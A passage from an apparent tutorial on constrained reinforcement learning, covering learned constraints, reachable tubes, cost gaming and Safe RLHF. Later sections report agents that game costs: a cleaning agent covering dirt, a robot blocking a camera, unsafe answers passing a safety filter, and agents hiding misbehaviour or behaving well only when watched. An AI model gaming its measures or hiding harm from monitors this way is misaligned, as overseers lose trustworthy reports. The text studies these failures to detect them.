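In the two-route example, suppose ζ starts close to 1 for both routes. The policy takes the short route on about 98% of trips and the demonstrators never do, so the update lowers ζ for the short route. The loop continues until the two behaviours match. Another term in the objective pulls ζ towards 1, so the network forbids no more than necessary. The network never outputs exactly 1, so even permitted actions have a small cost. A budget of zero would rule out every policy, so the researchers use a very small positive budget.

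Step 2 is slow because it trains a whole policy. To repeat it less often, the method reuses data from an older policy and reweights each time step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one. It retrains when the old and new policies would differ too much.

The experiments used a small racetrack and two simulated robots. On the track, the agent earned reward for driving onto certain squares, so an agent without the constraint moved back and forth on one of them instead of doing laps. Running backwards was easier for the robots, but the constraint forbade going further back than a fixed line. In all three tasks, both the method and a variant of GAIL matched the demonstrators. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators' and uses the classifier's output as a reward.

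The two methods differed when the researchers reused constraints learned on a four-legged robot to train a simple point-like robot with a different task and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from the training loop led to performance as good as the demonstrators'. With the GAIL constraint, the agents had no violations but earned less than agents that ignored the constraint, which suggests that it forbade too much. The result supports the idea that constraints can transfer between bodies, but the case is simple because the constraint was a line on the floor and the researchers gave the network only the robot's position for the transfer to the point robot.

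### Rival explanations for the same trips

A run of long trips is strong evidence against a demonstrator who knows both routes, wants only the known reward and has no constraint. It is much weaker evidence for a ban on the short route in particular. Several other explanations fit the same trips:

- **A narrower ban.** The demonstrators may have to avoid only the blind corner on the short route. This ban removes the same paths, so the two explanations have exactly the same likelihood.
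- **A penalty instead of a ban.** If each collision costs the demonstrators 50 points and β is 1, they take the long route on 99.8% of trips.
- **A missing part of the reward.** The long route may pass a charging point that the known reward leaves out.
- **A physical limit.** The demonstrators' robot may be unable to climb a kerb on the short route. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count such limits as constraints. In their example, a car avoids high speeds because of the law and strong acceleration because of its engine.
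- **Habit or ignorance.** One driver may make the same five trips without ever having considered the short route. The formula treats them as five independent choices, so it overstates the evidence.

These differences matter when the constraint is reused. A ban on the corner leaves other streets in the area open, and a ban that reflects a weak motor should not apply to a stronger robot. A wrong reward tends to make the learned constraint too strict. Yang and Sibai (2025) explain in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that if the demonstrators depart from the assumed task controller in safe places, the learner marks the places they skipped as unsafe.

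A positive budget adds another difficulty. The best policy under the budget of 0.05 takes the short route on 25% of trips, so recordings of it contain short trips and Scobee and Sastry's method cannot ban the short route. Without a ban, the maximum-entropy rule predicts at least 50% short trips for any β, which doesn't match the recordings either. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) addresses positive budgets by alternating between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint using all policies so far. Its tests included recorded highway driving.

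Even with such a method, a budget can look like a penalty. With β = 1, a penalty of about 25.5 points per collision also produces 25% short trips. A fixed penalty stops matching the budget when the collision rate changes, but this difference can't be seen in demonstrations at a single rate.

### Imperfect demonstrators and cautious agents

Scobee and Sastry's method requires that no demonstration breaks the constraint. If one driver in 1,000 takes the short route by mistake, a ban on that route has a likelihood of zero and the algorithm must choose a looser constraint. In principle, the network version should handle such mistakes better because it matches frequencies. It could give the short route a ζ close to zero but just large enough to allow one trip in 1,000.

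Even when trained on demonstrations without violations, the methods often do poorly on harder tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They compared their own method, SafeQIL, with others, including VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives the average cost per episode, with the average reward in brackets.

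| Task | Human | No constraint (SAC) | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0 (11.4) | 49 (27.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) |
| Point Circle | 0 (24.3) | 392 (58.8) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) |
| Car Button | 0 (14.1) | 299 (19.5) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) |
| Car Push | 0 (7.5) | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) |

In Point Goal, VICRL made the agent no safer. Its cost was 63, compared with 57 to 61 for PPO without a constraint, which is a fairer baseline than SAC because VICRL builds on PPO. The method of Anwar and colleagues had a similar cost in its better-performing setting. In the two car tasks, VICRL reduced the cost, but the car failed at its task. VICRL did well in Point Circle, where the only constraint is a boundary. The results suggest that these methods can recover a simple boundary but have trouble with hazards scattered among the places where the agent has to go.

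SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations, without trying to recover a constraint. The agent receives the normal reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which grows as the state looks less familiar. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of unfamiliar actions at the value of a similar demonstrated action. The printed formula for this cap selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it is worth checking before implementation.

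SafeQIL balanced reward and cost better than VICRL in the car tasks, but its average cost exceeded 25, the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit, in all four tasks. Each result averages three training runs, and in Car Button the variation between runs was as large as the average. The human demonstrators had no violations and, in three of the four tasks, earned much higher reward than SafeQIL.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

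Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that even an ideal method with perfect data generally recovers a larger set than the failure set the demonstrators' rule forbids. The failure set contains the states where the failure has already happened. The larger set, called the backward reachable tube, also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable.

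Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so at 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for a wall 1.5 metres away at that speed, with no room to turn, it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. The failure set contains only contact with the wall, while the tube contains every combination of speed v and distance x for which v²/2 is greater than x.

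Safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a rule against hitting the wall from a rule against entering the tube, because both rules produce the same demonstrations. A demonstrator who never hits the wall also never enters the tube, since entering it would lead to a collision. Avoiding the tube also means avoiding the wall, since the wall is part of the tube.

The second part shows that, of the two, an ideal learner finds the one that forbids the whole tube. In the first round of the loop, the learner has no constraint, and its entropy bonus makes it visit every state at least occasionally. The demonstrators visit every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best classifier for telling the two sets of visits apart assigns infinite cost to exactly the states that only the learner visits, which are the states in the tube.

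The assumption that the demonstrators visit every safe state is strong. With 40 recordings, a method could mark many safe states as forbidden because nobody drove there. Qadri and colleagues say that using several tasks makes the assumption easier to meet, since together the demonstrations cover more of the space.

They tested the result with a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. They trained one version that could speed up and turn quickly and another with about half that control, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which they computed with a standard numerical method, and the less agile car had the larger one. For a very agile system, the tube is almost the same as the failure set, which they say is why earlier work with such systems appeared to recover the true constraint.

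The tube is often more useful than the failure set for the robot that provided the data, because it indicates when the robot has to act. Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a control barrier function on the labels to act as a shield. They report that in four simulated systems, including a quadrotor, it performed about as well as one trained with the true labels.

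### Reusing the constraint on a different robot

A failure set is the same for every robot, but the tube depends on how the robot moves. Suppose a lighter delivery robot can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs only 0.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If its designer reuses the constraint learned from the heavy robot, the lighter robot has to start braking 2 metres before the wall, which is safe but unnecessarily slow.

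In the opposite direction, the learned constraint forbids only the states from which even the light robot would crash. A heavy robot trained with this constraint has to start braking 2 metres before the wall, which is the right distance for its weight, because braking any later would take it into a forbidden state.

Qadri and colleagues agree that a constraint learned from a perfectly agile robot transfers well to a less agile one. But they say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot makes a less agile one too cautious, which seems wrong when the robots differ only in how hard they can brake or turn. The more agile robot can then take every action the less agile one can, so if it cannot avoid failure from some state, neither can the less agile one. The less agile robot therefore already has to avoid every state in the more agile robot's tube.

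In theory, a transferred tube always contains the failure set, so it is never too loose, but it may be so strict that no policy can satisfy it. In practice, a network trained on limited data can also miss part of the failure set.

This may also explain the successful transfer by Anwar and colleagues. A simulated four-legged robot can probably stop soon after it starts to cross a line, so its tube would be hardly larger than the forbidden area.

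Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. For the heavy and the light robot, the forbidden set is then the light robot's tube, which still extends 0.5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second. The most agile demonstrators therefore limit how close the learned constraint can get to the failure set. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as the distance to the nearest person.

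### Several tasks and human feedback

Demonstrations of a second task can rule out explanations that fit the first. Suppose the short route to one customer passes a blind corner and a market square, and the demonstrators take a longer route that passes neither. These trips don't show which place is forbidden. If the best route to a second customer crosses the square but not the corner, and the demonstrators take it, then the square is permitted and the corner remains as the explanation.

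The multi-task method that Qadri and colleagues used, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, trains one policy per task under a shared constraint. It then chooses the constraint c that most separates these policies from the demonstrators:

maximise over c: (1/K) Σₖ [J_c(πₖ) − J_c(πₖᴱ)]

K is the number of tasks, and πₖ and πₖᴱ are the learner's and the demonstrators' policies for task k. The method averages over the learner's policies from all earlier rounds, so a new constraint should not permit what an earlier one correctly ruled out. All tasks must share the same constraint. If the second customer's deliveries take place at night, when different rules apply, the averaging mixes two constraints.

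CoCoRL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros describe, does not require known rewards. It treats any mixture of demonstrated safe policies as safe. This works for expected costs because the expected cost of a mixture is the weighted average of its policies' expected costs. If one group of demonstrators never takes the short route and another takes it on 20% of trips, the robot may take it on anywhere from 0% to 20% of trips. It cannot go up to the 25% that the budget allows, because no demonstrator has taken the route that often.

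People can label behaviour that careful drivers never show, so human feedback provides evidence that demonstrations lack. In the labelling method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator could mark a trip across the square as safe and a trip past the corner as unsafe, which would settle the question directly. But someone or something has to produce the unsafe trips first. Demonstrations are therefore the better source without a simulator, and labels are better when a simulator exists and the demonstrations fit several explanations.

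Another option is to account for uncertainty when learning the constraint. Methods like the one in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a chosen probability. Raising that probability usually makes the learned constraint stricter.

### Learning without unsafe data

The learning loop normally lets the agent try the short route to find out that the demonstrators avoid it, and that is dangerous outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this with a method called CF-KKT, which generates the risky behaviour in a learned model:

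1. Learn from the demonstrations how the robot moves.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, change its actions at random, and predict the resulting path.
3. Keep the path if its predicted reward, including the estimated value of the state where it ends, is higher than that of the original.
4. Train the constraint network to mark the kept paths as forbidden and the demonstrated steps as permitted.

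A perfect demonstrator would have taken a higher-reward path if one were permitted, so any path with a higher reward than the demonstration must break the constraint somewhere. Step 4 also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum, which relate the slope of the reward along a demonstration to the slope of the constraint.

The argument proves only that at least one step of a better path is forbidden, but the training raises the average predicted cost of the whole path. Harmless pavement before the blind corner could therefore get a cost too. Zhang and colleagues report that in their tests, most states on the selected paths were forbidden. An imperfect demonstrator is a bigger problem, because the method may treat a safe shortcut that the demonstrator overlooked as a violation.

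In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE also learns from recordings but needs some from policies that may break the constraint. For every method, the researchers counted the 15% of the map with the highest predicted cost as forbidden, so the score measures how well a method finds the region's location and shape more than its size.

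They then planned paths with each learned map. The table shows the share of time steps that the agent spent in the region that was actually forbidden.

| Maze | With the true map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Violations occurred in three mazes even with the true map, because the controller cut corners when following the planned path. In five tasks with simulated robots, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE, averaged over ten runs. In one of these tasks, a four-legged robot trained with CF-KKT still broke the constraint on about 15 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE. Only the constraint was learned without unsafe data. The researchers then trained the robots on recordings after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked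 as unsafe.

When the designer already knows the form of the constraint, a single demonstration can be enough to find its unknown threshold. For two robots that had to stay in front of a line at −3, a simpler version of the method placed the line at −2.98 and −2.05, respectively, while ICSDICE placed it at −1.23 and −3.99. Both estimates for the second robot are off by about one unit, but the simpler method's error only keeps the robot out of a safe strip, while ICSDICE's lets it into a forbidden one.

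## Checking whether the agent games the cost

All the safety measures so far, from the final policy's average cost to the longest run of costly steps, use the recorded cost. An agent games the cost when the recorded cost stays low but the harm it stands for still happens. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training increases reward while limiting only the recorded cost. If a harmful behaviour earns reward without adding to that cost, the agent tends to learn it. The resulting policy looks as safe on a training curve as one that does no harm, so the designer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

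### Harms that the cost omits

The earlier rule against damaging objects assigns no cost to soaking a cardboard box on the kerb. Suppose the delivery robot gains 1 point of reward by driving fast through puddles, and soaks a box on 30% of trips. Lowering the budget, even to zero, won't stop this, because soaking a box uses none of the budget.

To find omissions, someone has to look at the street instead of the log. An inspector could photograph it before and after a sample of trips and note every change an owner would mind. The inspector should not have the designer's list of fragile objects, because people with a list tend to check only what is on it.

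Wang and colleagues include a separate check in their definition of the cost design problem. They seek the cost function whose trained policy scores highest on a measure F, which can be evaluated only by running the policy. For ordinary budgets, however, F equals the policy's reward if its recorded cost is within the budget and a large negative number otherwise, so the robot that soaks boxes would get a high score. F can reveal an omission from the cost function only if it measures something outside that function, such as complaints from residents.

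### Harms hidden from the sensor

A cost function can target the right harm but fail to record it. If the robot's only contact sensor is on its front bumper, it can reverse round the blind corner on the short route every time and hit someone on 20% of trips without recording a collision. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that misled the model scoring it by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. Penalising only detected misbehaviour can teach an agent to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping.

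A second measurement that plays no part in training can show whether the agent is gaming the cost. Suppose the sensor records a collision on 5% of trips, but people who watch 100 randomly chosen trips see collisions on 12 of them. If the true rate were 5%, they would see 12 or more in fewer than one in a hundred such checks, so the sensor is probably missing collisions. The robot's observations must not reveal which trips people are watching, or it could learn to drive carefully only on those.

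### A cleaning robot that covers the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates this problem in a room of 5 by 5 squares, with four squares of dirt and a disposal bin. In an episode of 40 steps, the agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over dirt. It must carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so a covered square counts as clean. The true score, which the agent never receives, is the number of units that reach the bin.

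Osei first ran two hand-written policies in 20 random rooms to confirm that the sensor could not distinguish covering dirt from cleaning it up. Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, for 500 episodes in one fixed room. It earned reward for increases in the sensor score, plus a small bonus for moving toward dirt, or toward the bin when carrying dirt. This kind of bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

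The second trained agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and 1 at the end of the episode if it was still carrying dirt. Its training reward was the first agent's reward minus 2 points per unit of cost. It trained for 800 episodes, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning.

| Policy | Final sensor score (maximum 24) | Units in the bin (maximum 4) |
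|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the cost | 23 | 2 |

The agent without a cost covered dirt twice and delivered none. The agent with the cost never covered any.

The cost works well in this room because it measures exactly the difference between the sensor and the truth. Each unit of dirt can end up in one of four ways, and each changes the totals for the episode as follows:

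| What happens to the unit | Gain in sensor score | True score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor gain equals the true score plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives Osei's identity for any policy and any full episode:

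sensor gain = true score + cost

If the training reward subtracts λ points per unit of cost, the total reward is the true score minus (λ − 1) times the cost. With λ = 2, the agent in effect maximises the true score minus the cost, without ever receiving the true score. With λ = 0, the agent earns as much reward for hiding a unit as for delivering it, and hiding takes fewer steps.

Discounting weakens this argument. Osei's agents use a discount factor of 0.95, and the cost for undelivered dirt arrives only at the last step. If the agent picks up a unit 39 steps before the end, it gains 1 point immediately, while the penalty of 2 is discounted to about 0.27. Picking up dirt therefore raises the discounted return even without delivery if at least 14 steps remain. The agent may have done this in the experiment. Osei writes that the final policy abandoned no dirt, but reports a total cost of 1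 for it. Without any covering, that cost can only come from a unit that the agent picked up and never delivered.

The published figures conflict in another place. The sensor score starts at 20, so a final score of 23 is a gain of 3. Osei reports this total for the agent with the cost, but the reported total for the other agent is 2, which would give a final score of 22.

Osei also derives a guarantee for a hard limit. If the cost of an episode can never exceed K, the true score is at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. A policy that does nothing also satisfies this, since all three totals are zero. Osei did not train an agent with a hard limit, but suggests enforcing one by ending the episode after K violations. However, this can break the guarantee. With K = 1, an agent that covers one unit while carrying another has gained 2 on the sensor and delivered nothing,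 and the episode ends before the cost for the carried unit applies. By the guarantee, the true score should be at least 1, but it is 0.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to hide dirt without any instruction to do so, and that a well-chosen cost can accompany a large improvement. It is weaker evidence that the cost caused the improvement:

- The agent with the cost also had demonstrations and 300 more episodes. Osei reports no agent with demonstrations but without the cost. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the true score fell back towards that of the agent without a cost. The cost was therefore not enough by itself.
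- Osei used one room layout for training and testing, and reports a single run of each final policy.
- Osei wrote the cost knowing both ways to cheat. A designer who doesn't know them can't write this cost, and the identity fails as soon as a third way exists, such as pushing dirt under a cupboard that the sensor does not cover.

### Harms postponed

The discounting problem is larger on longer tasks. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A robot that is certain to hit someone at that step is therefore within its budget of 0.05.

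Waiting in the depot would not help the robot, because its reward would shrink by the same factor as the cost. Delaying the cost helps when the reward comes first. Suppose the robot earns its 10 points at the start of a trip, and the 20% risk of a collision comes 138 steps later, on the way home. The discounted cost is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is within the limit, so the robot can take the short route every time. It has 200,000 collisions in a million trips, four times as many as the designer intended.

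The simplest test is to add up the costs without discounting. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports experiments in which the algorithms train their value networks on discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted totals. Without discounting, the certain collision at step 300 counts as 1 instead of 0.049. The total still omits harm after the episode ends, so the designer should also run some episodes well past the usual length.

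A tighter budget can prevent the problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a limit δ on the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ is enough to meet this limit. With discounting, the paper's correction amounts to lowering the budget to δγᵀ, where T is the last step. Each unsafe step adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so the expected discounted cost is at least γᵀ times the probability of entering an unsafe state. Keeping that cost within δγᵀ therefore keeps the probability within δ. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and T = 300, the budget is about 0.00245. The robot may then collide at the first step on only 0.245% of trips, rather than the 5% that δ allows, so the correction is about 20 times too strict for early harms.

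### Episodes that end early

Cost per episode also falls when the episode is short, as with the hopping robot that fell over before it could break the speed limit for long. Lagrangian training can encourage this. Suppose each step on a crowded pavement earns 0.1 points and has an expected cost of 0.01. With λ = 20, each step is worth −0.1, so the robot does best to end the trip at once, and it learns to tip over if that ends the episode without adding any cost.

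*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test for a related fault in training code. An agent can move between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Code that is biased towards ending episodes does badly in the first version and well in the second. Evaluating only on a task where the bias helps would hide the fault.

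Evaluators can test a trained policy by dividing its cost by the number of steps and recording how each episode ended. Two robots may both average five costly steps per episode, but if one drives for 1,000 steps and the other tips over after 50, their cost rates are 0.5% and 10%.

A designer can also assign a cost to an unfinished task. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of units in the video game StarCraft, with a cost for each unit lost. If an episode ended with enemies still alive, surviving units usually counted as lost too. When the weight on the cost was very high, the agents avoided combat and won no battles, and their recorded cost was 8, the size of the whole team. If survivors had not counted as lost, a team that avoided combat could have had a cost close to zero.

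Ending episodes can also improve safety. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses early termination to turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP with the same optimal value function. This discourages violations only if the agent loses reward when the episode ends, which is the opposite of what happens on the crowded pavement.

### Errors in a cost model

A cost model that is accurate on average can still underestimate the cost of a policy trained against it, because training favours actions whose cost the model underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how the estimates themselves become too low. When a policy is over budget, some algorithms update the estimated future cost using the lowest estimate among the next actions. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost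 of 0.05, and each estimate is independently 0.03 too high or too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.02 three times out of four and 0.08 otherwise, so it averages 0.035, although each estimate is correct on average.

Shmueli and Shperberg measured the error in a learned simulator, which their agents use to practise without acting in the real environment. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred, by about a third in two of the settings they describe. With an error of that size, a delivery robot that collides on 7.5% of trips would appear to collide on 5%, which could be exactly its budget. They therefore set the multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes and use predicted cost only to improve the policy.

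They also show that measured costs cannot correct every error. In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between a safe action with no reward or cost and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The budget is zero. The model's training data contain no example of the harm, so it predicts a cost of zero for both actions. The measured cost of 1 exceeds the budget, so the multiplier λ rises without limit. But λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the predicted value stays at 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, and the agent always chooses the unsafe one.

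The delivery robot would behave the same way if its cost model's training data contained no collisions. With a step size of 40 and an initial λ of 1, λ would reach 6,001 after 1,000 rounds, and the robot would still take the short route every time. An ordinary Lagrangian method avoids this problem because it uses measured costs to update both λ and the policy.

A multiplier that keeps rising while the measured cost stays the same may mean the cost model is missing a harm. This warning would disappear if the multiplier were updated from the predicted cost instead of the measured cost. A more direct test is to measure what share of real harmful events the model flags in situations the current policy encounters. If there are no recorded events, the designer may have to stage some, for instance by driving the robot into a dummy.

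*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a related failure in language models. The system samples N answers to a question, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. "Safety hacking" means that the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter, and the reward model always scores them above safe ones. The probability of returning one is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 samples and more than 99% for 500.

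Safety hacking provably becomes certain as the number of samples N grows if the highest reward scores go to unsafe answers often enough relative to safe ones. This can happen even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small. In a toy problem with 1% unsafe answers that pass the filter, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers sampled 256 answers per prompt from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to judge which were unsafe. With a reward model from Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. These rates are estimates,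 since the separate classifier also makes mistakes. Whether selection increases a filter's errors depends on which answers the reward model prefers, so a designer should test the filter on the selected answers as well as on typical ones.

### What reward-hacking theory implies for costs

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

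so that an improvement on one function can make things worse on the other. They prove that, over all stationary policies, two functions can avoid this only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected totals being linear in the occupancy measure, which is as true of costs as of rewards. Unless a recorded cost ranks all policies exactly as the real harm does, or one of the two never varies, some policy must therefore have a lower recorded cost than another and do more harm.

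One of their examples shows why randomised policies matter. A robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If it must clean the same rooms every day, a worse set of rooms never earns more reward than a better one. If it can randomise, it can clean only the attic, on half of all days, which earns 0.5 on both the reward and the true measure. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the reward and 1 on the true measure, so the worse policy earns more reward.

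For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic ones, a useful unhackable substitute always exists if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition on visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it as a correction. The delivery robot shows why the condition is needed, because it has only two deterministic policies and any substitute that gives them different values ranks them either correctly or in reverse. The theorem is of limited use for CMDPs because their best policies usually randomise.

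A budget can still limit harm when the recorded cost ranks policies incorrectly. If the recorded cost is at least as large as the real harm for every state and action, its expected total is also at least as large, so any policy within the budget keeps expected harm within it too. A cost for coming close to pedestrians meets this condition, since every collision involves coming close. It may rank a route through a crowded but harmless square as worse than the short route, which makes it hackable by the definition above, but a budget of 0.05 expected approaches per trip still limits expected collisions to 0.05 per trip.

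The guarantee fails if the cost is too low anywhere the agent can go. Suppose the robot can also drive through the loading yard, which has a reward of 10 and a 15% chance of a collision. The sensor misses a third of the collisions there, so the recorded rate is 10%, and the best policy under the budget uses the yard on half of all trips. The log then shows collisions on 5% of trips, while the real rate is 7.5%. A designer who is unsure about a cost should therefore overestimate it, especially for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

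Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to relying on a reward alone. This is reasonable for harms that the cost covers, but a constraint does not correct the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly specified reward. For example, if the delivery robot earns its reward when it scans a parcel at the door, it could scan the parcel and then drive away with it without causing any collisions.

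*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. They stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies in question. So the theorem is a good reason to test a cost, but it does not predict how often the test will find a problem.

### Proven, demonstrated and conjectured failures

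The discounting example is arithmetic, and the theorem on hackable functions, the counterexample with the uninformed cost model and the limit result on safety hacking are proven under their assumptions. These results show that a failure can happen, or must happen under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

The demonstrated evidence about costs is narrow. An agent in one simulated room learned to cover dirt, and one combination of filter and reward model selected more unsafe answers as the number of samples grew. Learned simulators underestimated cost in most of Shmueli and Shperberg's runs. The evidence is broader for rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

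An agent training under a cost budget could plausibly learn on its own to delay a harm, avoid a sensor or end an episode to reduce its cost, but this is a conjecture that none of these experiments shows. Osei's first agent hid dirt from the sensor that supplied its reward, and it had no cost to evade. The language-model experiment selected among finished answers and did no training. Shmueli and Shperberg measured an error that training could exploit, but didn't test whether their agents exploited it.

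An experimenter could easily test this directly in Osei's room by applying the cost for covering dirt in only half of the squares, then checking whether the agent shifts to covering dirt in the other half.

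## Applying cost constraints to language models

A chatbot faces a choice much like the delivery robot's. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the chatbot can give detailed instructions, which help the user but might also help a burglar, or it can refuse, which is safe but doesn't help the user. The CMDP fits this problem with few changes. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after one response. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. In training algorithms, each action instead adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far, and the reward and cost arrive with the last token.

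Reward and cost are harder to measure for language models because no sensor can detect a harmful sentence. Both scores come from trained networks instead. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Most methods also subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the starting model, so that the policy does not drift into odd text that happens to score well.

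### Separate labels and a zero point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a chatbot on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. With a single comparison, each annotator has to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked annotators to judge the two separately. They describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning.

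The annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

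The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model needs the safety labels as well, because rankings only determine differences. Adding 100 to every cost would leave every ranking the same, so a budget would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of 0. The probability that an annotator labels an answer with cost C as unsafe is then

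P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 means a 50% probability that the answer is unsafe, a cost of 3 about 95%, and a cost of −3 about 5%. Unlike the robot's collisions, this cost can be negative. It also mixes confidence that an answer is unsafe, which comes from the labels, with how harmful the answer is compared with others, which comes from the rankings. On test data, the cost models from three rounds of training classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly and ranked about 75% of pairs correctly.

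Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. This result conflicts with *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which recommends a classifier, but the comparison used one starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### The multiplier and three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. The budget d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Training follows the usual Lagrangian loop, except that λ changes on a logarithmic scale:

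ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d)

This keeps λ above zero, but it makes a small multiplier change slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 points over budget, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 to only 0.102. A multiplier that shrank while the model was safe may therefore need many updates to recover.

The estimate of J_c also comes from the cost model, so a rising λ cannot reveal a harm that the cost model misses.

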